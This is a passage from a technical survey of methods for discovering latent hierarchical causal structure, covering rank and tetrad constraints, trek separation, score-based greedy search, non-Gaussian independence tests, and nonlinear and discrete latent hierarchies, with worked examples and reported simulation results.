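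For example, let L1 and L2 be independent hidden variables with variance one. The first group is X1, X2 and X3, with loadings, or weights on L1 and L2, of (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so X1 is L1 plus noise, X2 is L2 plus noise, and X3 is L1 + L2 plus noise. The second group, Y1, Y2 and Y3, has the same loadings. The block of covariances between the groups is

$$\Sigma_{XY} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

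The determinant of the matrix is zero because the third row is the sum of the first two. With three hidden variables between the groups, it would usually be nonzero. With only one hidden variable, every two-by-two determinant would be zero, but the one in the top left corner is 1. The rank is therefore two, and so is the number of hidden variables. A learner needs at least three variables in each group to distinguish two hidden variables from three, because a two-by-two block cannot have a rank above two however many hidden variables there are.

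*Trek Separation for Gaussian Graphical Models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2010) shows exactly what the rank counts in any directed acyclic graph where each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent Gaussian noise. The result uses treks. A trek between two variables is a pair of directed paths from a common source, one to each variable. Either path may have no edges, in which case the source is one of the two variables. The covariance of two variables is a sum over all the treks between them, and each trek contributes the noise variance of its source times the weights along its edges. In the modified example, with h1 as the root, three treks connect B and C.

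| Trek | Product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| B ← h1 → h2 → C | 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.270 |
| B ← h2 ← h1 → h2 → C | 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.130 |
| B ← h2 → C | 0.64 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.230 |

The total is 0.63, the correlation of B and C.

Let U and V be two groups of variables. A pair of sets (C_U, C_V) trek-separates the groups if every trek between them meets C_U on its path to U or C_V on its path to V. Sullivant and colleagues proved that

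$$\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_{U,V}) \le \min\big(|C_U| + |C_V|\big),$$

where the minimum is over all separating pairs, and that equality holds except for special values of the weights. The proof expands determinants of the block as signed sums over sets of treks. Sets whose treks overlap on the same side cancel out, so what matters is the largest number of treks that do not overlap. By Menger's theorem, a classical result about graphs, this number equals the size of the smallest set of nodes that blocks every path.

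In the modified example, every trek from A or B to C or D passes through h2 on its way to C or D. This one variable separates the groups, so their block has rank one and the tetrad constraint holds even though B has a second parent. If G replaces D, the separating set must contain both h1 and h2, and the constraint fails.

The theorem includes the tetrad constraint (the rank-one case) and conditional independence as special cases. U and V are independent given a set C exactly when the block between U ∪ C and V ∪ C has rank |C|. Rank can also reveal unobserved separators, which no test of conditional independence can do. One variable may count twice if some treks cross it on the way to U and others on the way to V. *Nested Covariance Determinants and Restricted Trek Separation in Gaussian Graphical Models* (2018) adds that trek separation does not explain every constraint a graph imposes on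 a covariance matrix, so rank-based methods leave some information unused.

### Clustering with tetrads

The first algorithms to go beyond trees used only rank-one constraints. BuildPureClusters (Silva et al., 2006) and FindOneFactorClusters (FOFC; Kummerfeld and Ramsey, 2016) look for sets of observed variables whose only parent is the same hidden variable, called its pure children.

Three pure children of the same hidden variable give three equal tetrad products with any fourth variable. A learner can take three variables, add each remaining variable in turn, and accept the three as a cluster only if the products are equal every time. When E is added to the original running example, A, B and E pass this test with both C and D. No cluster contains C and D, because h2 has only two children.

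If B has its second parent, the three products for A, E, B and C are 0.252, 0.252 and 0.397. The test correctly rejects A, B and E as a cluster, but this leaves only A and E, which are too few to form one. The methods therefore require at least three pure observed children for every hidden variable. Once the clusters are known, their members can stand in for the hidden variables in further rank tests, which show how the hidden variables are related, even if those relations don't form a tree. The three-child requirement is often easy to meet in a new questionnaire by adding items, but it excludes any hidden variable whose children are all hidden.

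### Latent atomic covers

Huang, Low and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, removed that restriction. Their observed variables still have no children and all relations are still linear, but an observed variable may have several hidden parents, and whole layers of the hierarchy may be hidden. Rank cannot always distinguish the individual members of a group of hidden variables, so the method looks for groups. A set of k hidden variables is a latent atomic cover if it meets three conditions:

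1. It has at least k + 1 pure children, which may themselves be hidden. A pure child has no parents outside the set.
2. It has at least k + 1 other neighbours.
3. It does not split into smaller covers that account for the same pure children.

When k is two or more, children that depend on only one of the k variables together count as one child towards the first condition. Huang, Low and colleagues compare these numbers with those of earlier methods, which needed 2k or 3k observed children for each group.

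A cover needs at least k + 1 variables on each side because a block's rank can't exceed its number of rows or columns. A rank of k is therefore evidence of a constraint only if the block has more than k rows and more than k columns.

The original running example does not meet the conditions, because h1 has only three neighbours instead of the required four. Three were enough for the tree methods only because they assumed the graph was a tree. We can write h1 = 0.6 h2 + g, where g is noise independent of h2. Then A = 0.54 h2 + 0.9 g plus its own noise, and B = 0.48 h2 + 0.8 g plus its own noise. This describes another graph, in which h2 and g are both parents of A and B. Both graphs give the same six correlations, so if a variable may have two parents, we cannot tell them apart from the data.

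Adding a third child of h1, E, to the data distinguishes the two graphs. The block between {A, B} and {C, E} has rank one if h1 is the only parent of A, B and E. In the other graph, its rank is two unless the loadings of A, B and E on h2 and g happen to be in the same proportion. The learner has to assume that such coincidences do not occur. Under this assumption, called rank faithfulness, every low rank in the distribution follows from the graph and would remain if the weights changed.

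The example with L1 and L2 violates this assumption. Because X3 and Y3 have the same loadings, every covariance between these two variables and the other four is 1, so the block has rank one. For most other loadings, the same graph would give a rank of two. A learning algorithm that relied on rank would assign X3 and Y3 a single hidden parent of their own. The usual defence of the assumption is that exact coincidences have probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution.

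Two further conditions apply to the whole graph. If two covers share descendants, one must contain the other or lie among its pure descendants. A cover of size k that lies between two others must have 2k more neighbours, so that the algorithm can check whether it separates them.

### Testing a rank on samples

Sample blocks almost always have full rank, so the learner needs a test for the true rank. Huang, Low and colleagues use one based on canonical correlations. The first is the largest correlation between any weighted sum of one group and any weighted sum of the other. The second is the largest that remains among sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The number of nonzero canonical correlations equals the rank of the block.

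For groups of p and q variables and N samples, Bartlett's statistic for the hypothesis that the rank is at most r is

$$-\Big(N-\frac{p+q+3}{2}\Big)\sum_{i=r+1}^{\min(p,q)}\log\big(1-\alpha_i^2\big),$$

where α_i is the i-th largest sample canonical correlation. If the hypothesis is true, the statistic has approximately a chi-square distribution with (p − r)(q − r) degrees of freedom.

The formula in the 2022 paper sums from i = 1 to max(p, q), which must be a misprint. There are only min(p, q) canonical correlations, and a test of rank r has to leave out the r largest, since the hypothesis allows them to be nonzero. In the original running example, the block between {A, B} and {C, D} has one nonzero canonical correlation, of 0.51. With 100 samples, this term alone adds about 29 to the printed statistic, while the 5% threshold with one degree of freedom is 3.84, so a test coded as printed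 would reject the correct rank almost every time.

### Three phases

The algorithm of Huang, Low and colleagues builds the hierarchy from the bottom up and then corrects it.

The algorithm finds clusters by testing groups of variables from an active set, which at first contains all the observed variables. Starting with k = 1, it tests groups of at least k + 1 active variables against all the others. When a group's block has rank k or less, the algorithm merges the group with any overlapping groups, creates a cover of the corresponding size as their parent, and replaces them with the cover in the active set. It then returns to k = 1. If no group passes, it raises k by one. Hidden variables in the active set have no data, so the algorithm uses their observed pure descendants instead, which does not change the rank under the conditions on the graph.

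In one of the paper's examples, with 16 observed variables, the algorithm first finds two single hidden variables. At k = 2 it finds three pairs, one of which absorbs one of those single variables. It then groups these covers under higher-level covers.

**Refining clusters.** Even with exact ranks, the first phase can form wrong clusters because it groups variables before it has found the whole hierarchy. In another example, three observed variables have three different hidden parents, but two hidden variables separate all three from the rest of the data, so the algorithm puts them in one cluster under a false cover of size two. Huang, Low and colleagues call such a set a bond set, and they prove that bond sets are the only source of wrong clusters when the ranks are exact. To correct these clusters, the second phase works down from the top of the hierarchy. At each cover, it removes the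 cover and its parents, collects the cover's children, siblings and grandparents, and runs the first phase again on only those variables.

**Refining edges.** The clusters are now correct, but members of a cluster may also have edges between them. Suppose L2 and L3 are both children of L1, and the learner wants to know whether an edge joins them as well. Let L1 have variance one and two more children, X1 and X2, with loadings of 1. If L2 and L3 have loadings a and b, the block between {L2, X1} and {L3, X2} is

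$$\begin{pmatrix} ab & a \\ b & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has a determinant of zero. An extra edge from L2 to L3 with weight c would make the determinant c times the noise variance of L2. A rank of one therefore means that L1 alone separates L2 from L3, and the algorithm removes the edge. Putting a child of L1 on each side has the same effect as conditioning on L1, which is not in the data.

The same kind of test can orient some edges. If L2 and L3 each share an edge with L4 but not with each other, the algorithm adds L4 to one side of the block and then to the other. If both additions raise the rank, L4 is a common effect of L2 and L3, so both edges point to L4. Standard rules then orient any other edges whose direction follows from these.

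### Simulation results

Huang, Low and colleagues compared their algorithm with Chow–Liu grouping (CLRG), FOFC and GIN, a method designed for non-Gaussian noise. They generated data from trees, from measurement models in which every hidden variable has observed children, and from general hierarchies. The table gives the average share of clusters of observed variables that each method recovered exactly when the noise was Gaussian.

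| Graph | Samples | Rank method | FOFC | GIN | CLRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hierarchy | 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0 |
| General hierarchy | 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Tree | 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Tree | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Measurement model | 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Measurement model | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |

The rank method was clearly the best on general hierarchies, but it still missed many clusters. It recovered 60% of them, including clusters of hidden variables, with 2,000 samples and 73% with 10,000. The share of wrong entries in the adjacency matrix, which records the edges, fell only from 11% to 10%.

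The zeros for CLRG on trees are surprising, since CLRG was built for trees. Huang, Low and colleagues attribute them to the strict measure, under which a cluster counts as wrong if one variable is misplaced. The strong edges may also have contributed. The weights ranged from 0.5 to 5 in absolute value and the noise variances from 1 to 5, so a child with weight 3, noise variance 3 and a hidden parent of variance 10 would have a correlation of 0.98 with that parent. If the comparison kept the merging threshold of 0.9 from Choi and colleagues' experiments, CLRG would have deleted many genuine hidden variables.

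### What the output leaves open

With unlimited data, the algorithm recovers the graph's Markov equivalence class, after some simplification. Graphs in the same class have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same patterns in which two unconnected variables point to a third. Any arrow that these patterns do not fix could point either way. A tree where every variable has at most one parent has no such patterns, so all the directions between hidden variables remain undetermined, as before.

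The simplification loses two kinds of detail. In some chains of covers of equal size, the algorithm merges a cover into its parents, much as a tree-learning algorithm removes a redundant hidden node. It also draws an edge from every member of a cover to every pure child of that cover, whether or not the edge exists, because the ranks are the same either way.

Covariances also cannot identify the individual members of a cover whose members share all their parents and children. If two independent hidden variables L1 and L2 both affect the same children, then (L1 + L2)/√2 and (L1 − L2)/√2 are also independent, have the same variances, and explain the same covariances with different loadings. This is the rotation problem in factor analysis. An analyst can therefore report that two hidden variables lie behind a cluster, but needs further assumptions to identify each one.

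### Observed variables with children

*A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lets observed variables have children too, so an observed variable can cause hidden ones or lie between them. Its algorithm, RLCD, has to decide whether two dependent observed variables have an edge between them or only share hidden causes.

Observed variables X1 and X2 have no edge if there are sets S and T of other observed variables for which

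$$\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_{S\cup X_1,\;T\cup X_2}) = \operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_{S,T})$$

and the rank rises by two when both variables join both sets. The equality means that adding X1 to one side and X2 to the other creates no new connection. The second requirement excludes the trivial case in which S and T already determine one of the two variables.

In the original running example, take A and C as the two variables, with S = {B} and T = {D}. The block between B and D has rank one, as does the block between {A, B} and {C, D}. The block between {A, B, C} and {A, C, D} has rank three. A and C therefore have no edge between them, although no observed variable makes them independent. When S and T are the same set, the condition becomes ordinary conditional independence. Without hidden variables, RLCD returns the same graph in large samples as the PC algorithm, the standard method for that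 case.

A related comparison, between the rank a graph implies and the actual rank, detects hidden variables. In the running example, each pair of observed variables remains dependent given any of the others, so a learner that uses only conditional independence would connect all six pairs. With those edges and no hidden variables, the block between {A, B} and {C, D} should have rank two. Its actual rank is one, so a hidden variable must lie between the groups.

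RLCD also extends atomic covers to sets that contain observed variables. If t of the k variables in a cover are observed, the cover needs only k + 1 − t pure children and the same number of other neighbours. The algorithm recovers the Markov equivalence class in the limit of infinite data if the graph meets further conditions, which Dong, Huang and colleagues describe as much weaker than earlier ones.

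### Replacing tests with a score

All these algorithms make a long series of yes-or-no decisions. A score-based method instead fits whole graphs to the covariance matrix and compares them. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (Ng, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing the graph with the fewest degrees of freedom among those that can generate the observed covariance matrix. With finite data, the method uses BIC, which rewards fit and penalizes degrees of freedom.

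The original running example has five edges and four observed variables, which gives nine degrees of freedom for the ten distinct entries of the covariance matrix and leaves one constraint, the tetrad. The alternative graph with h2 and g also satisfies the tetrad constraint, so it has nine degrees of freedom too, although counting its six edges the same way would give ten. Because the two graphs impose the same equality constraints on the data, no score based on fit and degrees of freedom can distinguish them. Ng and colleagues prove that their score selects a graph with the same equality constraints as the true one, under a version of faithfulness that covers all such constraints. Identifying the graph itself requires assumptions about its structure.

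They do this for two sets of assumptions. Under the assumptions of tetrad clustering, the degrees of freedom equal the number of edges plus the number of observed variables. Under a restated version of the conditions for latent atomic covers, they subtract k(k − 1)/2 from this sum for each group of k hidden variables with the same parents and children, because a rotation can remove that many edges without changing the fit. They prove only that the result is an upper bound, but simulations of over 10,000 graphs support their conjecture that it is exact for the simplified graphs the search considers.

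The search tries every allowed graph, which limits it to small problems. Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Score-Based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models*, put the number of candidates in their own model class at more than 300 million for 10 observed variables and 20 trillion for 11. Their algorithm, LGES, searches greedily instead:

1. Start with half as many hidden variables as observed ones, with edges between all the hidden variables and from each of them to every observed variable.
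2. Delete edges from hidden to observed variables, keeping each deletion if the maximum likelihood stays within a small tolerance of its previous value. Discard the hidden variables that turn out to be unnecessary.
3. Delete edges between groups of hidden variables by the same rule.

The starting graph contains the true graph, so it can fit any data the true graph generates. Deleting a needed edge imposes a false constraint and lowers the likelihood, so with unlimited data the search stops at the right equivalence class.

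The guarantee holds for the generalized N factor model of Dong, Ng and colleagues. Its hidden variables are divided into groups, and each group of k has at least 2k observed children whose parents are exactly that group. Members of a group share all their neighbours and have no edges among themselves. Having 2k children lets the learner put k on each side of a block, as in the test for edges above. The original running example qualifies because h1 and h2 have two observed children each, but the alternative graph does not because no observed variable has g as its only parent.

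| Method | Each hidden variable or group of k needs | Observed variables | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOFC | 3 pure observed children | one hidden parent, no children | tetrad tests |
| Huang, Low and colleagues | k + 1 pure children and k + 1 other neighbours, hidden or observed | several hidden parents, no children | rank tests |
| RLCD | as above, less the observed members of the cover | may have children | rank tests |
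| Ng and colleagues | either of the first two sets of conditions, with some changes | no children | all graphs, by score |
| LGES | 2k observed children with exactly these parents | several hidden parents, no children | greedy, by score |

No set of conditions in the table is the weakest in every respect. LGES allows almost any relations between groups of hidden variables but requires them all to have observed children. The conditions based on latent atomic covers allow covers whose children are all hidden, but restrict how the covers relate to each other.

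### Accuracy with limited data

Dong, Ng and colleagues tested LGES on 20 random graphs with an average of 15 observed and 5 hidden variables. The table gives the F1 score for the edges, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of estimated edges that are correct with the share of true edges found.

| Samples | LGES | FOFC | RLCD | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
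| 500 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The advantage of LGES, the score-based method, over RLCD shrinks from 0.27 to 0.06 as the sample grows. FOFC does well on small samples but improves little with more data, as expected of a method whose assumptions many of these graphs violate. At 100 samples, the graphs from LGES and FOFC are almost equally far from the true equivalence class, at 20.9 and 20.8 edge changes, although the paper describes LGES as the best on both measures.

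Ng and colleagues found a similar pattern for their exhaustive search. On hierarchies with 100 samples, it had an F1 score of 0.92, against 0.57 for the rank method of Huang, Low and colleagues. At 10,000 samples, the scores were 0.98 and 0.88. On models with one hidden parent per observed variable, FOFC scored 0.90 with 100 samples, but four of its twelve runs ended in an error. The greedy search seems to be almost as accurate as the exhaustive search. With seven observed variables, it scored 0.88 in 14 seconds, while the exhaustive search took an hour and a half to score 0.89. With eight, the exhaustive search took more than 100 hours.

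Both comparisons drew their true graphs from the class that the score-based method assumes, so they show its performance under favourable conditions. Ng and colleagues kept every weight at 0.5 or more in absolute value, while Dong, Ng and colleagues drew weights uniformly between −5 and 5, so about one in fifty was within 0.1 of zero. This difference may partly explain why Dong, Ng and colleagues report lower F1 scores, although their graphs were also larger.

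### Near-coincidences and early mistakes

A distribution can satisfy rank faithfulness and still be too close to violating it for the difference to be detectable in a realistic sample. In the example with L1 and L2, suppose Y3 has loadings of 1 and 1.2, which no longer match those of X3, and every noise variance is one. The block between {X3, Y3} and the other four variables now has rank two, but its second canonical correlation is only 0.08. With 500 samples, Bartlett's test at the 5% level would detect this correlation only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 1,800 samples, or about 130 if the second loading were 2 instead of 1.2.

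Paths that nearly cancel cause the same problem. If B had a weight of 0.5 on h1 and −0.3 on h2, its covariance with h2 would be 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0, and B would appear unrelated to C and D. With a weight of −0.25 on h2 instead, its correlation with C would be 0.045, which takes about 2,000 samples to reach two standard errors. Exact cancellation has probability zero, but near-cancellations can occur in many places in a hierarchy with many weights, and a few hundred samples may not be enough to tell them from exact ones.

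A wrong decision at the bottom of the hierarchy also affects the layers above. If the test wrongly finds rank one for X3 and Y3, the algorithm gives them a hidden parent that does not exist and replaces them with it in the active set. Tests of the next layer then use X3 and Y3 as proxies for that parent.

The opposite mistake can do more damage. Suppose the test wrongly rejects rank one for A and B, a true pair of siblings, so both stay in the active set when the algorithm moves on to k = 2. A and B contribute only one dimension between them, so if they are grouped with any third variable, the group's block with the remaining variables has rank at most two and the group qualifies as a cluster. The rule that merges overlapping clusters could then put every active variable under the same two hidden parents. At the 5% level, the test wrongly rejects rank one for about one true pair in twenty.

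The second phase does not reliably correct such errors, because it targets bond sets, which occur even when the ranks are exact, and it relies on the same tests. If a hierarchy depends on 20 independent decisions and each is right 98% of the time, all 20 are right only about 67% of the time.

A score reduces this risk because it evaluates each change by the fit to the whole covariance matrix, so one badly estimated block has less influence. Some risk remains in a greedy search such as LGES, which only deletes edges. If sampling error makes a necessary edge look unnecessary, no later step restores it. The tolerance in LGES works much like a significance level, since a larger value gives a sparser graph and loses more weak edges.

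## Non-Gaussian, nonlinear and discrete hierarchies

The rank and score methods of the previous section rely on covariances, which cannot determine the direction of many edges. When the noise is non-Gaussian, the data contain information beyond covariances that can orient edges, even between hidden variables. Nonlinear functions and discrete hidden variables make the models more realistic for data such as images, but identifying these models requires other assumptions in place of linearity.

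### How non-Gaussian noise reveals direction

Suppose X and N are independent fair coin flips with values −1 and 1, and Y = X + N. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of one and a residual equal to N, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of one half and a residual of (X − N)/2. This residual is uncorrelated with Y, as a regression residual always is, but it depends on Y because it is zero when Y is −2 or 2 and is −1 or 1 when Y is 0. A learner who assumes that one variable causes the other can therefore conclude that X causes Y. If X and N were Gaussian, the residual in each regression would be independent of the regressor, because jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent.

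This test, the independent noise condition, assumes that X and Y have no hidden common cause. *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs* (2020) extends it to linear models with hidden variables. Take two groups of observed variables, U and V, and find weights ω, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of U uncorrelated with every member of V:

$$\omega^T E[UV^T] = 0.$$

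The generalised condition, GIN for short, holds if the weighted sum is also independent of V.

To see it at work, keep the coefficients and variances of the running example but make h1 and all the noise terms non-Gaussian. Write e_A for the noise in A, and so on, and n for the noise in h2, so that h2 = 0.6 h1 + n. If U is {A, B} and V is {C, D}, the weights are 0.8 and −0.9, and

$$0.8A - 0.9B = 0.8\,e_A - 0.9\,e_B.$$

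The hidden variable h1 cancels, leaving only the noise in A and B. This noise is independent of C and D, so the condition holds and A and B are siblings.

The direction of the edge between h1 and h2 follows from pairing A with C. With B as the only member of V, the weighted sum is

$$0.6A - C = 0.6\,e_A - e_C - 0.9\,n,$$

and none of these terms affects B, so the condition holds. With D in place of B, the weights change and the result is different:

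$$A - 0.6C = 0.576\,h_1 - 0.54\,n + e_A - 0.6\,e_C, \qquad D = 0.42\,h_1 + 0.7\,n + e_D.$$

The two are uncorrelated because the contributions of h1 and n to their covariance cancel. But both contain h1 and n, so they are dependent unless h1 and n are Gaussian. The condition holds with the other child of h1 and fails with the other child of h2, so h1 comes before h2, whereas in the Gaussian version the choice of root was only a convention.

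According to *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the condition requires a set of variables, smaller than U, that blocks every trek between U and V on the side leading to U. Low rank allows the blocking variables to be on either side, so it cannot distinguish the two cases above.

Orienting edges this way requires noticeably non-Gaussian noise. If h1 and every noise term had an exponential distribution shifted to mean zero, the square of A − 0.6C would have a correlation of about 0.32 with D, which would reach two standard errors with about 40 samples. If the skewness were 0.2 instead of the exponential distribution's 2, the correlation would be about 0.04 and would need roughly 2,000 samples. As a reason to expect non-Gaussian data, Xie and colleagues cite Cramér's theorem that a sum of independent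 terms is exactly Gaussian only if every term is. But a sum of many small terms can still be close enough to Gaussian to hide the direction.

### Orienting a whole hierarchy

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Linear Non-Gaussian Latent Hierarchical Structure*, turn the condition into an algorithm called LaHME. Each hidden variable must have at least three neighbours and at least two pure children, which may themselves be hidden. The running example meets these requirements. Unlike the tree methods, LaHME allows several paths between two variables and effects between hidden siblings.

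The algorithm first locates the hidden variables from the bottom up:

1. Find groups in which every pair of variables satisfies the condition with all the variables outside the group.
2. Merge groups that share a parent, and add a hidden variable for each parent not already found.
3. Replace each group with its parent, use one of its members as a stand-in for the parent in later tests, and repeat.

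A second stage orders hidden siblings that affect each other. For two such siblings, the algorithm applies the test used above for h1 and h2, but also adds one child of each common cause to U and another to V, so that the weighted sum can also cancel the common causes. The sibling that precedes all the others then joins the set of common causes, and the algorithm looks for the next one. Finally, rank tests remove unnecessary edges. With unlimited data, the procedure recovers the whole graph, including edge directions, but in the worst case the number of tests grows factorially with the number of observed variables.

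Xie and colleagues tested LaHME on four known graphs, the largest with 15 observed and 9 hidden variables, using strongly skewed noise and ten runs per setting. With 1,000 samples, it failed to recover the exact graph in one to three of the ten runs, depending on the graph. With 10,000 samples, it made no errors. The earlier GIN algorithm, which requires every hidden variable to have observed children, matched it on one graph but failed in every run on the others. CLRG and CLNJ, the two forms of Chow–Liu grouping, failed in every run on all four graphs.

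One of those graphs was a tree, and both forms of Chow–Liu grouping got its number of hidden variables wrong by three. Xie and colleagues suggest that these methods failed because they were designed for Gaussian and discrete data, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because a linear tree imposes the same constraints on correlations whatever the noise. Strong edges may again have led Chow–Liu grouping to merge genuine hidden variables into their neighbours. Heavy-tailed noise also makes estimated correlations less reliable.

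In another test, Xie and colleagues gave the observed variables Gaussian noise. With 10,000 samples, the failure rate stayed at zero on two graphs and rose to 20% and 30% on the others. This violates the assumptions only mildly, because the hidden variables kept their non-Gaussian noise. In the calculation for h1 and h2, the direction depends on h1 and n, not on the noise in the observed variables.

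The 2023 paper extends the method to groups of p hidden variables that share children. Each group needs 2p pure children, which may be hidden, and at least one other neighbour. The rank method of Huang, Low and colleagues needs p + 1 pure children and p + 1 other neighbours, so neither set of requirements is always easier to meet.

### Nonlinear functions and invertibility

The cancellation of h1 in 0.8A − 0.9B depends on linearity. If A depended on h1² and B on h1³, no fixed weights would remove h1 from their weighted sum. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) allows each variable to be any differentiable function of its parents and independent noise, and variables may be vectors.

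A learner then cannot recover a hidden variable's scale. If z is a hidden variable, z³ contains the same information, and replacing z with z³ leaves the data unchanged if the functions below it are adjusted to match. Kong and colleagues therefore aim to recover each hidden variable up to an invertible transformation. The estimate and the true value determine each other, but equal differences in the estimate need not correspond to equal differences in the variable. If the variable is a vector, the estimate may also mix its components.

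The graph must meet two conditions: each hidden variable has at least two pure children, and no directed path joins two variables that share a parent. The second condition rules out the hidden siblings that LaHME can order.

The most demanding assumption is invertibility, which requires the observed variables together to determine every hidden variable and noise term exactly. The running example violates this assumption because the four numbers A to D come from six independent sources (h1, n and four noise terms), and no smooth function can recover six independent numbers from four. This did not matter in the linear Gaussian model, because learning required only the correlations, not the exact value of h1. In the nonlinear model, each observed variable would have to supply more than one number. If A to D were images with thousands of pixels each, they could contain enough information, but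 the map from sources to pixels would still have to be invertible.

The proof begins with a smaller model of two observed vectors,

$$v_1 = g_1(z, s_1), \qquad v_2 = g_2(z, s_2),$$

where z is what they share, and s₁ and s₂ are specific to each. The functions g₁ and g₂ need not be invertible separately, as earlier work required, but the pair (v₁, v₂) must determine z, s₁ and s₂. Every component of z must influence both vectors, and the derivatives of the functions must vary enough over their range. Linear functions have constant derivatives, so they need a separate version of this last condition. If a fitted model of the same form reproduces the distribution of v₁ and v₂ exactly, its estimate of z is an invertible function of the true z.

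To apply this to a hierarchy, the learner takes one observed variable as v₁ and all the others as v₂. The two share the parent or parents of v₁. In a version of the running example with high-dimensional observations, A and B would each give an estimate of h1. Each estimate would predict the other perfectly, so the learner would merge them. A variable with two parents gives an estimate that predicts both parents perfectly, but neither parent alone predicts the estimate, so the learner splits it. The estimated parents then replace their children in the active set, and the process repeats. A parent can enter the set only once all its children are in it, since otherwise the set would contain both a variable and its ancestor. Kong and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the hidden variables and the graph, including the direction of every edge.

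That proof assumes that the learned model matches the true distribution exactly. A neural network trained on a finite sample does not, and gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. Kong and colleagues therefore measured how well trained networks recover z, using R², the share of variation in the true variable that the estimate can predict. In data where v₁ depended only on the positive parts of z and v₂ only on the negative parts, their method scored 0.93 when all three hidden vectors had two components. A method that assumes both functions are separately invertible scored 0.67. With four components each, the scores were 0.89 and 0.67. The data were designed to violate the second method's assumption, so the comparison shows how much accuracy is lost by making that assumption when it is false.

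The tests for perfect prediction also become a matter of degree. In a simulated hierarchy with five observed variables, estimates from true siblings predicted each other with an R² between 0.83 and 0.86, while the R² was about 0.55 for estimates from variables with no common parent. The estimate from the variable with two parents predicted the others with an R² of 0.86 to 0.90. An analyst would have to choose a threshold between those ranges, and the theorem does not provide one.

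The gap was narrower for images. Kong and colleagues cropped each handwritten digit twice and rotated each crop twice, which gave four views in two pairs. Views from the same crop predicted each other's hidden variable with an R² of 0.65 to 0.78, compared with 0.42 to 0.53 for views from different crops. The algorithm found the correct pairs, but its input was 64 features from a pretrained network, not the raw pixels.

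### Discrete concepts beneath continuous data

Many properties that people recognise in images are discrete, such as a dog's breed or the shape of its ears, while lighting and size vary continuously. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models an image as x = g(d, c), where d is a list of discrete concepts and c contains the continuous attributes. Higher-level concepts explain the dependence among those in d, much as breed explains why certain ears and noses occur together.

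The first task is to find the joint state of d for each image. Suppose x = c + 3d, where d is 0 or 1 and c lies between 0 and 1. The data fall in two separate intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, so x determines d. If c ranged from 0 to 4, the intervals would overlap and a value of 3.5 could come from either state. Kong and colleagues exclude such overlaps by requiring g to be invertible. For images, each joint state of d corresponds to a surface in the space of possible images, and invertibility keeps these surfaces from touching. The values of c must also form a connected range. Otherwise, a gap in the range of lighting, for example, would look like another concept.

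The theorem allows the surfaces to be arbitrarily close together because its proof assumes complete knowledge of the distribution. With a finite sample, two surfaces would be almost impossible to separate if they were much closer together than neighbouring images within each one.

Tensor decomposition then splits the joint state into individual concepts, provided that, for any two concepts, each affects some part of the image that the other doesn't. Ears and eyes would satisfy this because each has its own region. Every combination of hidden states must also have positive probability. This is a strong requirement for a hierarchy of breeds and features, since a breed that never has floppy ears would violate it. The result identifies the concepts up to their order and the names of their states.

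Once the learner has the states of d, it still has to recover a hierarchy of discrete variables. The rank of a joint probability table is still informative, but it is limited by the number of hidden states, not the number of hidden variables. A rank of four could come from one separating variable with four states or from two binary ones. Kong and colleagues choose the more detailed description by assuming that no hidden variable can be split further and that no two hidden variables have the same neighbours.

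Their graphical conditions allow several paths between hidden variables, which makes them more general than latent trees and an earlier model by Gu and Dunson that arranges binary hidden variables in strict levels. The observed variables in the 2024 result can be continuous, but they must preserve all the information in the concepts directly above them.

Kong and colleagues support the theory with experiments on synthetic data and on latent diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They interpret each noise level as a level of the hierarchy. Heavy noise hides details such as the shape of an eye, so a network working at that level has to rely on broader concepts. The experiments are consistent with this interpretation but do not show that a diffusion model recovers the true concepts. The theorem applies to a model that fits the distribution exactly and satisfies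 all the conditions above, and ordinary diffusion training does not enforce these requirements.

### Learning the graph by gradient descent

LaHME and the nonlinear algorithm of 2023 build a graph one decision at a time, so an early mistake can cause later ones. A differentiable method starts with many possible edges, gives each a continuous weight, and adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent. A penalty pushes the weights of unnecessary edges towards zero. Ng and colleagues offer continuous versions of their score for some linear Gaussian models as a faster alternative to searching every graph.

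*Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (2024) applies this approach to nonlinear hierarchies. It gives conditions under which the data determine the structure, reports better accuracy and scalability than earlier methods, and includes an application to images. Avoiding a long series of tests helps when there are many variables. But the objective can have several local optima, so gradient descent may not find the graph even when the data determine it. As with EM, it is sensible to compare the results of several random starts.

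### RAMP: nonlinear inference on a known tree

The 2026 method *RAMP* takes the tree from the analyst instead of searching for it, and uses neural networks to learn what the hidden variables represent. The observed variables can be complex, such as images, and the relations between hidden variables can be nonlinear.

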